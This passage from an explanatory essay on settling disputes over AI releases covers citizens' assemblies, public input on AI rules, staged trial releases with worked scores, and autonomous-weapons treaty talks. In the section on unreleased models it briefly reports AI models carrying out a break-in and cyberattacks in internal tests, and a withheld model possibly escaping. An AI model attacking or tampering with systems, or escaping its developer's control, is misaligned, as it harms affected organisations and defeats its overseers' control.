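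A panel's recommendation can also fail in a referendum because of a threshold set beforehand. British Columbia's assembly recommended a new voting system nearly unanimously, and almost 58% of the province's voters supported it in 2005. The government had required 60%, so the old system stayed.

### France's 149 proposals

President Emmanuel Macron called the French climate convention after protests over a fuel tax. From October 2019 to June 2020, 150 people chosen by lot worked on how to cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% from 1990 levels by 2030 while treating people fairly. Macron promised that their proposals would go "without a filter" to a referendum, to parliament or straight into regulations.

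The convention produced 149 proposals. Macron accepted all but three, rejecting a tax on dividends, a lower motorway speed limit and a change to the preamble of the constitution. Ministers and officials then rewrote many of the rest, and parliament passed a climate law in 2021. The members later met again and rated the government's response 3.3 out of 10 on average.

Counts of how many of the proposals France adopted vary. Ministers said that most of the accepted proposals were in force or on the way. Reporterre, an environmental news site, found in 2021 that the government had taken up only about 10% of the proposals unchanged. Both counts can be honest, as the proposal on domestic flights shows. Members wanted to end flights on routes where a train takes less than four hours. The law set the limit at two and a half hours, which affected only a few routes. One could record that proposal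 as adopted, weakened or, with some justification, refused.

### How often authorities follow panels

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD)'s multi-country report *Innovative Citizen Participation and New Democratic Institutions* (2020) had data on what happened to recommendations in 55 cases. Authorities had taken up more than half of the panel's recommendations in about three-quarters of these cases, and none in about one in ten. Bürgerrat's *Catching the deliberative wave* (2020) summarises the report's general conclusion that such participation leads to better policies and can build trust.

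These figures probably overstate the panels' influence. The 55 cases were fewer than a fifth of those the OECD had collected by then, and an authority that ignored its panel has little reason to record that it did. The collection has since grown to 733 cases from 34 countries, according to OECD's *Innovative citizen participation*. To qualify, a panel needs members chosen by lot, at least a full day of meetings and a commission from a public authority, according to Civic Tech Field Guide's *OECD Deliberative Democracy Database (2023)*. The last condition excludes panels that campaigners organised because no authority would, and those presumably had less influence.

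Counting recommendations also gives each of them the same weight. A council that accepts nine suggestions about cycle paths but refuses a tenth, to close a road, scores 90%. The French convention could fall near the top or the bottom of the OECD's range, depending on whether weakened proposals count. For a deployment dispute, the cases most worth studying are those in which a panel asked a powerful body to do something it had good reason not to do, and an average across hundreds of local plans gives little information about them.

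### Public input on AI

Several AI companies and governments have asked the public for advice about AI since 2023.

| Organiser | Who took part | Question | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | About 1,000 Americans | Which rules should a chatbot follow? | One principle in the rules for a later model |
| Meta, 2023 | About 1,500 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States | Which principles should guide chatbots? | Unclear |
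| Taiwan's digital ministry, 2024 | About 450 people, selected to mirror the population | What should be done about fraudulent online adverts, many of them made with AI? | A law making platforms verify advertisers |
| Belgian government, 2024 | 60 people chosen by lot | What should the European Union aim for on AI? | A report to policymakers |
| OpenAI, 2025 | More than 1,000 people from many countries | Which of several answers to a contested request is best? | Some wording in the company's rules for its models |
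| State of California, 2026 | Any resident who wished | What should the state's priorities on AI be? | A report meant to guide policy |

Anthropic's exercise, Collective Constitutional AI, is the most thoroughly documented. Participants, who already knew something about AI, proposed 1,127 rules for a chatbot and cast 38,252 votes on them. About half of the resulting ideas overlapped with the company's own list. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, then trained one small model on the public's rules and another on the company's. The two did about equally well on tests of language and mathematics, but the model trained on the public's rules showed less bias on questions about social groups. In 2024 Anthropic made a small product change that it credited to this research, adding a principle on respect for disability rights to the rules for its Claude 3 models.

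In 2023, OpenAI gave ten outside teams $100,000 each to test ways of consulting the public. For its 2025 survey, staff turned participants' disagreements with the company's rules into proposed amendments. The company adopted some, left others for later work and declined the rest. Meta and Fishkin's group at Stanford held deliberative polls, which Meta called community forums, including a later one on AI agents in countries such as India and Nigeria. Meta said the results would inform its work but did not promise to follow them, so outsiders have trouble tracing any effect.

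None of these exercises asked whether a company should release a particular system. The companies asked how a model they had already decided to offer should behave. For the flaw-finder, the equivalent would be asking citizens how it should word a refusal to a suspicious customer. The Belgian panel met after negotiators had settled the AI Act's main terms. California's exercise produced broad themes, such as holding companies accountable for harm. *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026) mentions one participant who wanted tests for bias before a model's release. The state opened the exercise to everyone instead of selecting people by lot, so the themes show the views of residents who were interested enough to take part.

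Taiwan came closest to breaking a deadlock. In March 2024 the government sent 200,000 text messages to random phone numbers and selected the panel from those who answered. Members discussed fraudulent adverts online in small groups and proposed requiring platforms to verify advertisers and share liability for fraud. Parliament passed a law along those lines by July. Platforms had resisted such duties, but few voters would dispute that fraud is harmful, so the members had less to reconcile than a panel on the flaw-finder would have.

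*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, published in September 2026 by the political scientist Hélène Landemore and Taiwan's former digital minister Audrey Tang, proposes a citizens' assembly on the speed of AI development. The assembly would reflect the diversity of humanity and be independent of both governments and AI companies. Anthropic's and OpenAI's chief executives had just said that the frontier should be paced, but each company and each government fears that its rivals will not slow down. Landemore and Tang compare this to a stag hunt, a game in which everyone does best by cooperating but anyone who doubts the others will settle for a smaller, safer gain. They argue that companies and governments would hold back if they could verify what the others were doing and trust whoever judged it. Evaluators whom the companies engage, and who apply the companies' own risk thresholds,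 cannot reassure a rival. Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign begun by groups that work on public participation, is also pressing for citizen deliberation within international talks on AI governance.

### Promise, question and deadline

The panels that ended a dispute shared three advantages. Someone with the power to act had promised beforehand what would happen after the vote, as Moon did. The question was narrow enough that everybody could tell whether the authority had kept to the result. A deadline or a mounting cost also forced a conclusion. The pause at Shin-Gori, for example, cost KHNP more than 30 billion won a month, so the panel could not continue indefinitely. The French convention had an emphatic promise and a deadline, but it gave 149 answers to a very broad question, which let ministers follow some and alter the rest. The Japanese panel had a fairly narrow question, but no promise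 that could bind the next government.

There are too few cases to show which of these conditions matters most. A promise to obey a panel may also partly be a sign that its recommendations were already likely to be adopted, because leaders make such promises when they can tolerate either answer. Moon's panel gave him a respectable way out of an expensive pledge, and Irish politicians wanted abortion settled without having to settle it themselves.

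In the worked table, the party that the default favours (the clinics and town councils under withholding, the developer under full release) would refuse to make this promise, because a panel could only leave it worse off. The promise therefore usually has to come from a body that can change the default, such as a regulator or a legislature. In the United States, where frontier developers need no approval to release a model, a panel's influence over a release would depend on the developer's goodwill unless a law gave its verdict some effect.

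A narrow question can also shut out a compromise such as delayed publication. One remedy is to let members add options during their first weekend and then close the list.

### Who chooses the question

The strongest criticism of the companies' exercises is that the companies choose the questions. DemNext's *Public deliberation can't be an afterthought in AI governance* reports a speech by Claudia Chwalisz, whose organisation promotes citizens' assemblies. She welcomed the experiments at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, but objected that the companies set the agenda, often leave out the most important questions, and treat the results as advice. She also criticised exercises that ran only online, used narrow samples or left out people who knew little about AI. She asked whether a process that a company commissions can ever be democratic oversight of that company, or is a sophisticated way of seeking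 legitimacy.

A sponsor can address part of this by publishing its commitments before it selects the panel. These would include the exact question, the options, what the sponsor will do after each possible result, and by when. Macron's promise of "without a filter" left unclear what would happen to a proposal that ministers disliked. A developer could commit, for example, not to release the flaw-finder for twelve months if a majority chooses withholding. If it put this in the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires it to publish, the state might be able to fine it for ignoring the panel. Nobody has tested that, and the developer could try to rewrite the framework first.

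Publishing the commitments makes the result harder to ignore, but a sponsor can still choose a question to which every answer suits it. To prevent this, opponents need a say in the wording. In the flaw-finder dispute, the clinics could have a veto over the question but not over the answer. If withholding is the default, they might use that veto to stall, so an independent chair should be able to settle the wording after a fixed number of weeks.

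Landemore and Tang's independent assembly would avoid the problem because no company or government would control its agenda. But no one would be obliged at the start to follow its recommendations, whereas Moon could bind himself to the Shin-Gori panel because the decision was otherwise his. Companies and governments could promise in advance to follow an assembly they do not run, but they would give up control of both the question and the answer. It is hard to see why a company ahead of its rivals would agree to that unless the rivals made the same promise.

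## Trial, staged and reversible release

A party that won't accept a decision permanently may accept it for six months, in one region or for a short list of customers. It has less to lose, it will learn something before it has to decide again, and the decision can still be reversed.

Vetted access limits who may use a system, as vetted release does in the worked table. A geographic pilot limits where the system operates. An expiry date limits how long a release lasts and makes ending it the default, so people who want it to continue have to win the argument again. Automatic withdrawal ends a release when an agreed measure reaches an agreed level. For most of the trading day on American stock exchanges, for example, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 share index from the previous day's close automatically halts trading for 15 minutes.

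### A six-month trial of the flaw-finder

The clinics and town councils scored vetted release at 45. Suppose this score is the average of two outcomes they think equally likely, a loss of 20 if attacks stay rare and a loss of 70 if attacks become common. They accept an average loss of at most 40, so they refuse the release.

The developer then proposes a six-month trial. If attacks stay rare, vetted release continues. If they become common, the developer withdraws the model, and the clinics return to the loss of 10 they have under withholding. Suppose the scores cover the 30 months before a better model replaces this one, so the trial takes up a fifth of the period. Suppose also that the trial always shows correctly whether attacks are rare or common, and that only the clinics' losses depend on the attacks.

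| Party | Bar | Permanent vetted release | Trial, if attacks stay rare | Trial, if attacks become common | Average for the trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 60 | 40 | 40 | 80 | 60 |
| Security regulator | 45 | 20 | 20 | 36 | 28 |
| Clinics and town councils | 40 | **45** | 20 | 22 | 21 |

If attacks become common, the clinics lose 0.2 × 70 + 0.8 × 10 = 22, which is within their bar whatever the trial finds. The developer only just accepts. With a three-month trial, its average loss would be 62.5, because a bad result would delay the model's release for longer.

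The trial does not have to be very accurate. If it misses a fraction m of the bad cases, the clinics' average loss is 21 + 24m, which stays within their bar until m reaches about 0.79. But they would be taking a larger gamble, since they lose the full 70 if the trial misses a wave of attacks. Clinics that refuse anything worse than the default would reject even a perfect trial, because its average loss of 21 exceeds the default's 10.

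### When no result would change a vote

Now suppose the clinics score vetted release at 45 whether attacks are rare or common, because they object to anyone putting patients' records at risk without asking. They will vote no again even if a six-month trial records few break-ins. Evidence from a trial cannot break a deadlock that is purely about values. An organiser can avoid a wasted trial by first asking each party which result would change its vote, as in the earlier check for value disagreements.

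A time limit might help even without any evidence. Releasing the model for part of the 30 months works like the earlier mix of sectors, and any share from 60% to about 86% of that time meets every bar. But this is a compromise over how much exposure the clinics will accept, and it fails if they think any exposure violates a right.

People can also misjudge how they will feel about a change. From January to July 2006, Stockholm tried a charge on driving into the city, after most residents had told pollsters they opposed it. Traffic across the boundary fell by about a fifth and rose again when the charge stopped. That September a narrow majority in the city voted to keep the charge, and it became permanent in 2007. A trial suited this dispute well because the dispute was partly factual, with many opponents expecting the charge to achieve nothing. Most voters in the neighbouring municipalities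 that held their own ballots rejected the charge, but the government went ahead anyway.

### Trials that become permanent

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a dilemma in correcting technologies. Early on, a technology is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about its harms to say what should change. By the time the harms are clear, people and investments depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. One of his cases was lead in petrol, which refineries and engine makers had adapted to long before governments acted against it. He concluded that people should favour technologies whose mistakes show up quickly and cost little to fix.

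The expiry dates in the US Patriot Act followed Collingridge's pattern. Congress passed the Act weeks after the September 11, 2001 attacks and set 16 of its surveillance powers to expire at the end of 2005. The expiry dates made the powers easier for doubtful members to accept. In 2006 Congress made 14 of the 16 permanent. One of the other two, a power to demand business records, lapsed in 2020 after several extensions. An expiry date guarantees another vote, but by then the agencies rely on the power and can point to cases where they used it.

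AI systems are easier to withdraw than leaded petrol in one respect, because a company that runs a model on its own computers can switch off access in an afternoon. After a government order in June 2026, Anthropic made its Mythos 5 model unavailable and apologised to customers for the disruption. If a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, anyone can keep a copy and the company cannot withdraw it. Users come to depend on the model in both cases. If vetted banks dismissed their own flaw-hunters during a trial of the flaw-finding model, withdrawing it would leave them worse off than before the trial.

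### Harms that remain after withdrawal

Withdrawing a model does not bring back stolen records, and attackers keep what they learned from published repairs. Suppose that after a bad trial the clinics' loss falls from 70 to only 40, instead of to 10. Their loss over the whole period is then 0.2 × 70 + 0.8 × 40 = 46. The average of the good and bad cases is 33, still within their bar, but they have an even chance of exceeding it.

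The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that when a choice is irreversible and better information is coming, even a decision maker who doesn't mind risk has a reason to keep the choice open. This supports a trial only if the trial itself is reversible. When the first month could do lasting damage, it is better to gather evidence without releasing the model, for example by running it on copies of the clinics' systems.

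### Disputes over the trigger

In the bad case, the developer loses 80 if it has to withdraw the model and 40 if it does not, so it has an incentive to argue that the bad case has not occurred. It can say that the criminals used another company's tool, or that clinics have started reporting break-ins they used to ignore.

Random variation in the number of break-ins makes the argument worse. Suppose clinics normally average four break-ins a month, and a real wave of attacks would raise the average to ten. The parties agree that eight in one month will trigger withdrawal. If break-ins happen independently, an ordinary month has a 5% chance of reaching eight, so a six-month trial has a 27% chance of at least one false alarm. Requiring two such months in a row cuts that to about 1% and still catches a real wave 96% of the time, but the clinics suffer at least one more month of attacks before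 anyone acts.

A milder consequence for a bad result also gives the developer much less reason to contest the count. If a bad result leads to the earlier option of delayed publication instead of withdrawal, the developer loses 48 instead of 80, and the clinics lose about 36, which is within their limit.

### Adaptive management in fisheries and forests

Environmental managers have the longest experience of deciding by trial. Ecologists including C. S. Holling and Carl Walters developed adaptive management in the 1970s. Managers state rival hypotheses about an ecosystem, choose a policy partly for what it will teach them, monitor the results and adjust. This was supposed to let them act while experts disagreed.

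Reviewers have found that managers seldom finish the cycle, though published papers are an incomplete record of what managers do. In 1997 Walters reviewed 25 planning exercises for rivers and coasts. Seven had led to large experiments, and he thought only two of those were well designed. Ten years later he counted about 100 attempts, most of which had never produced an experiment. He blamed a lack of money for monitoring, officials who would not admit uncertainty, and a shortage of people willing to do the work. In 2013 Martin Westgate, Gene Likens and David Lindenmayer found 54 projects that claimed to practise adaptive management, only 13 of which had published monitoring data from it.

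Sometimes the default hindered trials. The Northwest Forest Plan of 1994, meant to end a bitter fight over logging and the northern spotted owl, set aside ten areas for experiments. Managers ran few experiments there, partly because the rules protecting rare species required them to show that an experiment was safe before starting it.

The regulation of duck hunting has gone better. Biologists had long disagreed about whether the ducks that hunters shoot would mostly have died anyway. In 1995 the US Fish and Wildlife Service gave equal weight to four models of the mallard population. Each year it compares their forecasts with a count of the birds, gives more weight to the models that came closer, and uses the result to choose among a few predefined seasons. It helped that each decision lasts one year and that the count already existed. The people involved had also agreed on an objective,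 so their remaining disagreement was mostly about facts. The scheme has recommended the most generous season nearly every year since 1997, which has kept hunters content but provided little variation to learn from.

The legal scholars Robert Fischman and J. B. Ruhl read every published federal court opinion on adaptive management up to 2015. The faults judges criticised most were unclear objectives, missing thresholds, and thresholds that did not lead to any particular action. Parties to a trial release could check their agreement for the same three faults before they sign.

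### Driverless taxis in California

California licenses driverless taxis in stages, and cities have no power to refuse them. The Department of Motor Vehicles decides whether the cars are safe enough for the road, first for testing and later for deployment, and the Public Utilities Commission decides whether companies may sell rides. On August 10, 2023, the commission voted 3–1 to let Waymo and Cruise charge for rides at any hour throughout San Francisco. The city objected, and its fire chief described dozens of times the cars had gotten in firefighters' way.

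A week later a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, and the DMV had the company halve its fleet. On October 2 a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her in front of a Cruise car, which struck her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it pulled over. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented their safety. General Motors, which owned Cruise, stopped funding the taxi service in December 2024.

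The state therefore reversed half of its decision within eleven weeks, while Waymo's cars kept running. It could do so because it had the power to suspend the permit and because passengers had other ways to get home. But the suspension dealt with a different danger from the city's main complaints, which were about blocked streets and fire crews.

By 2026 the dispute was over Waymo. After its stalled cars added to gridlock on July 4, San Francisco's mayor asked the state for stricter rules during major events and emergencies (ABC7 San Francisco, *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown*, 2026). Four weeks later the commission approved service across the rest of the Bay Area, in Sacramento and in Southern California down to the Mexican border. Waymo planned to expand into these areas gradually (Maxwell, *Waymo Receives Approval to Expand Future Service to Entire Bay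 Area*, 2026).

On November 11 the California DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways because its cars had repeatedly driven into construction zones. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that the DMV called this "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped freeway rides in every market, having already halted them in California once that year. The ban lasts until the company corrects the problems, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations*.

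Restricting driverless cars on one kind of road is much easier than suspending them entirely, because riders keep most of the service and the company keeps most of its income. This is a sensible answer to Collingridge, since regulators are more likely to use a small correction than a ruinous one. But the restriction has not settled who should control the streets. *Push for local control of driverless vehicles continues* (Murga, 2026) reports that transport officials in San Diego were asking for more local control within a week of the ban. Better driving would not necessarily satisfy them, because they also object to someone else making the decisions.

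### Vetted access to frontier models

Anthropic's Mythos models are the closest real counterpart to the flaw-finder. In spring 2026 the company gave Mythos Preview to eleven partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, the model had already found thousands of flaws unknown to the software's makers. None of the eleven partners is a clinic or a council, though clinics and councils use software that some of the partners make.

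The clinics also have reason to fear published repairs. Anthropic found that Mythos needed 31 minutes to write an attack on a Windows flaw that was already public, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). A clinic that takes two months to install a repair is exposed for nearly all of that time.

Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reports that a handful of people in a private online forum gained access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced its limited release to vetted users. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a contractor's systems, and the group reportedly did not use the model for hacking (Arab News, *Anthropic's Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports*, 2026). Bloomberg relied on documents and one unnamed person, but anyone evaluating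 vetted release should still allow for some unvetted users.

Anthropic had said that wider access would depend on building adequate safeguards. In June, less than three months after the preview, it decided its safeguards were adequate and released Fable 5 to the public. Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5, but it hands risky requests about hacking or biology to a weaker model. OpenAI also has a vetted tier, in which its systems refuse fewer requests from approved defenders. The public and vetted versions therefore differ largely in their classifiers, which are programs that detect dangerous requests. If the classifiers fail, the public has something close to the vetted model.

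In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described a pause in the general release of the company's new frontier models. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the company paused release because its misuse classifiers were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models need. Amodei also delayed training the next model by at least six weeks, though *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that no particular incident prompted the delay. Amodei opposes a complete stop, which he calls "infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

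*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares rose on the news. One day's trading is weak evidence, but it counts against the assumption that investors always punish caution. Anthropic kept selling the models it had already released.

### Whether an unreleased model is safe

Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that some people at the two companies want to go further and keep future frontier models internal. This would remove most outside misuse, and a company can watch its own staff more closely than it can watch millions of customers. But an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", because the company's responsibility begins in training and includes its own use of the model.

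The record supports the spokesperson. Unreleased models carried out the Hugging Face break-in. SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic raised its rating for one class of risk, which includes models tampering with an organisation's systems, from "very low" to "low". Anthropic cited incidents such as cyberattacks by three of its models during internal tests. The article also describes an unreleased model that Anthropic's researchers were already using heavily to write software and automate engineering.

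The clinics' score of 10 for withholding the flaw-finder makes sense only if the developer leaves it switched off. If hundreds of engineers use it every day, it could escape and reach a clinic, and the clinics would get no repairs from it. They should ask what the developer will do with a model that it withholds. Anthropic, for example, delayed full internal use of one model while it tested further, and it will experiment with waiting two weeks before it uses a new frontier model to help train others. It has also given outside evaluators, including METR, "employee-like access" to its models. Outside evaluators matter for a trial because doubters have little reason to change their votes if a company tests a model in private and reports the result itself.

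Anthropic also decides for itself when its classifiers are good enough to resume general release, and it can rewrite its safety framework, as it did several times in 2026. In September, Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) had objected to leaving such decisions to an industry that polices itself, and noted that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow. Amodei's answer is legislation that would let a federal centre decide when a pause is warranted. This would take the decision away from the company with the most to lose from withdrawal, but the clinics would still need a way to tell the centre what they count as a bad result.

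## Decisions made without agreement

Parties can vote, bargain, convene a panel and run a trial, and still fail to agree on what to do with an AI system. The default outcome may then stand, or the parties may weaken the proposed agreement until everyone can sign it. Some of them may leave and write rules elsewhere, each place may decide for itself, or someone with enough power may impose a decision. Diplomats and farm ministers have tried all of these, and in 2026 examples involving AI began to appear.

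### Letting the default stand

Delay favours those who prefer the default, and the default varies by subject. Governments need no international permission to develop weapons that choose their own targets, so they can continue while diplomats discuss limits. Genetically modified (GM) crops in the European Union need approval before anyone may plant them, so delay favours their opponents.

The seed company Pioneer applied in 2001 for permission to sell farmers an insect-resistant maize called 1507. Twelve years later, an EU court ruled that the European Commission had unlawfully failed to act on the application. When ministers voted in February 2014, nineteen governments opposed the maize, five supported it and four abstained. Under the EU's system of qualified majorities, which gives populous countries more weight, that was not enough to approve or reject the crop. The Commission asked governments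 again in 2017, got no clear result, and did not approve it.

The lack of a decision had the same effect on Pioneer as a refusal, except that a refusal would have come with reasons to contest. This is the usual drawback of the default, which can last for decades and leaves the party that bears the loss with no decision to appeal.

### Two accounts of the harm from autonomous weapons

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons its members consider excessively cruel or indiscriminate, with a separate protocol for each kind. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). In Tsebelis's terms, each party is a veto player. The parties can still reach agreement, as they did in 1995 when they banned blinding laser weapons,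 which no army yet depended on.

States have been discussing autonomous weapons for more than a decade, and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has pressed for new law. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) defines these weapons as ones that, once someone has switched them on, select and strike targets without further human intervention. This definition includes even landmines. Many autonomous weapons are already in service. Most attack missiles, radars or warships in places without civilians, and a person can usually stop them.

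The ICRC's main concern about autonomous weapons is that the user doesn't know in advance who or what the weapon will hit, or exactly when and where. The laws of war require an attacker to tell soldiers from civilians, refrain from attacks that would cause excessive harm to civilians, and take precautions. The ICRC believes people must make these judgements, and that a commander cannot do so without knowing a strike's target and timing, unless tight limits narrow what could happen. It wants to ban autonomous weapons whose behaviour users cannot predict and those designed to target people. For the rest, it wants limits on targets, area and duration, along with human supervision.

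The United States gives almost the opposite account. *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies* (United States, 2018) argues that autonomy can spare civilians. Munitions can destroy themselves when they miss, software can warn commanders that civilians are nearby, and robots that scout ahead give soldiers time to think before they shoot. One example is the Thanh Hoa bridge in Vietnam, which survived seven years of American bombing until a handful of laser-guided bombs destroyed it. The United States (2019) added that existing law is a comprehensive framework, and Russia says much the same.

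At talks in March 2026, more than 70 states supported a binding standard of human control or judgement. The American delegation rejected the term "human control" and offered "good faith human judgement and care" instead, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026). The delegation argues that a fixed standard cannot suit both a defensive gun on a ship and a drone over a city, and would handicap the countries that obeyed it.

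Neither side's evidence quite addresses the dispute. People chose the bridge at Thanh Hoa and aimed the bombs, so the example supports better guidance more than it supports machines that choose targets. Critics of the American position cite Lavender, an Israeli system that listed tens of thousands of people in Gaza as possible targets. Officers reportedly approved many of them in about twenty seconds each, which is a good reason to doubt that human approval guarantees human judgement. But Lavender only recommended targets and left the strikes to people, so it falls outside the ICRC's definition.

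Better evidence would settle only part of the dispute. If trials showed that autonomous weapons halved civilian deaths, the ICRC might relax some of its proposed limits on attacks against vehicles. But it would probably still oppose autonomous weapons that target people, because it also objects to the loss of human judgement over life and death.

### Weakening the text until everyone signs

In September 2026, the Dutch foreign minister said that 128 countries had agreed on a text about lethal autonomous weapons after talks led by the Netherlands (The Express Tribune, *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*, 2026). Campaigners thought the major powers had already removed most of its substance. The parties still had to decide at a review conference in Geneva that November whether to start negotiating a treaty.

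Support for a binding treaty on autonomous weapons looked strong. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had set 2026 as the deadline for launching negotiations. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed a binding protocol, with a draft in 2027. The CCW committee chair suggested 2028 instead, with fifteen days of negotiation each year, according to Løvold's *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026). By the middle of the conference, Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a binding instrument, had announced that 98 states supported one (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). Jurist describes the 98 as "supporting or open to" negotiating such an instrument, and Reuters also put the number at around 100.

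The United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed. Russia's procedural objections forced some formal meetings to be cancelled, and most of the bargaining took place in private. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes in detail how the wording changed.

| When | What the parties would do | What they would produce |
|---|---|---|
| October proposal | Negotiate | A draft protocol by 2028 |
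| Thursday evening | "Negotiate", or perhaps "consider and formulate" | A "protocol", or perhaps an "instrument or instruments" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate | A "framework protocol", mostly to restate existing law |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate by consensus | An instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, 3:30 | "Elaborate" by consensus | An instrument |

Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, and some of his details come from unnamed delegates. Other reports describe the same result, in which a group of experts will work on a text in 2027 and 2028 and the parties will decide only afterwards whether it will be binding.

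The Swiss foreign ministry called the outcome of the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons "a significant step forward" in a statement reproduced in Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026). The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. A diplomat from a country that wanted new law said the outcome was "disappointing but could have been much worse", according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026).

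That diplomat had a point, because the expert group's mandate ran only until the conference. Without an agreed text, the talks might have ended, and the treaty's supporters would have lost the only forum that includes the countries with the most advanced weapons. Russia and the United States could accept that outcome more easily, so the treaty's supporters made most of the concessions.

The consensus rule mattered more than the balance of opinion. If the 98 states were all parties to the convention and all voted for negotiations, they would be 77% of the membership, enough for a two-thirds majority with twelve votes to spare. The consensus rule will still apply in 2028, so the states that blocked a binding text can block it again. The division dates back to at least 2021, when Human Rights Watch (2021) described most parties asking for a new treaty and a minority replying that existing law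 was sufficient.

Parties can agree on a weak text quickly once the deadline arrives, and it tends to last because it requires so little that nobody needs to break it. Meanwhile, people living where armies use the weapons bear the harm. A weak text can still be worth signing if it keeps the powerful parties talking or produces draft rules that others can use later. But like the vague statements that a citizens' panel might endorse, it can leave every party's losses unchanged, so each party should ask before signing what anyone will have to do differently.

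### Moving to another forum

Some observers and former military officials want the willing states to leave the CCW and write a treaty without the others. This has two precedents, both of which began when CCW talks disappointed many members.

In 1996 the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) tightened their restrictions on landmines but did not ban them. That October Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited any country that wanted a total ban on anti-personnel mines to return to Ottawa and sign one by the end of 1997. The final negotiations could settle disputes by a two-thirds vote, so no country had a veto. The United States asked for exceptions, including one for the Korean Peninsula, and withdrew when the others refused. Norway started a similar process on cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area, after the CCW failed to agree on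 negotiations in 2006.

| | Mine Ban Treaty | Convention on Cluster Munitions |
|---|---|---|
| Time from the start of the separate process to signing | 14 months | 22 months |
| Countries that signed at the ceremony | 122 | 94 |
| Parties now | About 160 | About 110 |
| Major powers that never joined | United States, Russia, China, India | United States, Russia, China, India |
| Members that have left | Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland, Poland | Lithuania |

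The Mine Ban Treaty has achieved a good deal without the largest armies joining. Its members have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. *Landmine Monitor*, which campaigners for the treaty publish, recorded more than 9,000 people killed or injured in 1999 and about 3,500 in 2013, though mine clearance and the end of several wars also contributed to the decline. The number has since risen above 6,000, and Myanmar's civil war is one of the main causes.

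Both treaties influenced countries outside them, but less reliably. The United States stopped exporting anti-personnel mines in 1992 and has paid for mine clearance in many countries. Barack Obama limited their use to the Korean Peninsula in 2014, Donald Trump lifted the limit in 2020, and Joe Biden restored it in 2022. Biden then sent mines to Ukraine in 2024, having already sent cluster munitions. The cluster convention also influenced American arguments. In its 2018 paper on autonomy, the United States cited the convention's provisions on self-destruct devices to support its own case, while noting that it was not a party and did not accept the ban as general law.

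A strict treaty that only some countries join can also make a weaker, broader compromise harder to reach. In 2011 the United States and others proposed a protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) that would have restricted some cluster munitions and allowed the rest. More than fifty countries objected, and the proposal failed. Many of them had already banned cluster munitions by treaty and objected that the protocol would make the weapons legitimate again. By opposing it, they gave up some limits on countries that would never have joined their treaty.

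Recent departures show how the treaties fail. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states gave the required six months' notice and left the Mine Ban Treaty between December 2025 and February 2026. They cited the threat from Russia, which had never joined and was laying mines in Ukraine on a vast scale. The treaty does not let a member at war withdraw until the conflict ends, so Ukraine announced in 2025 that it was suspending its obligations instead. Other members disputed whether this was legal. In March 2025, Lithuania became the first country to leave the cluster munitions convention.

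An agreement that binds only its members works best when they benefit from their own restraint whatever outsiders do. A government that lays no landmines spares its own farmers and children, even if a distant power keeps its stockpile. That benefit looks smaller to a government that fears invasion, such as Poland's. Restraint on autonomous weapons probably also brings less benefit, because a country fears the other side's drones more than its own. Even so, a treaty might discourage suppliers, and it would give US allies a reason to ask for stricter rules in joint operations.

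The same test applies to AI companies. Suppose five developers of flaw-finding models agree to vetted release and a sixth releases its model to everyone. Each of the five accepts a loss of 40 instead of 5. If the sixth model is as good as theirs, the clinics suffer nearly as many break-ins as before. The agreement helps the clinics only if the sixth model is weaker or arrives later. A delay of a few months could be long enough to install repairs.

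### Letting each place decide

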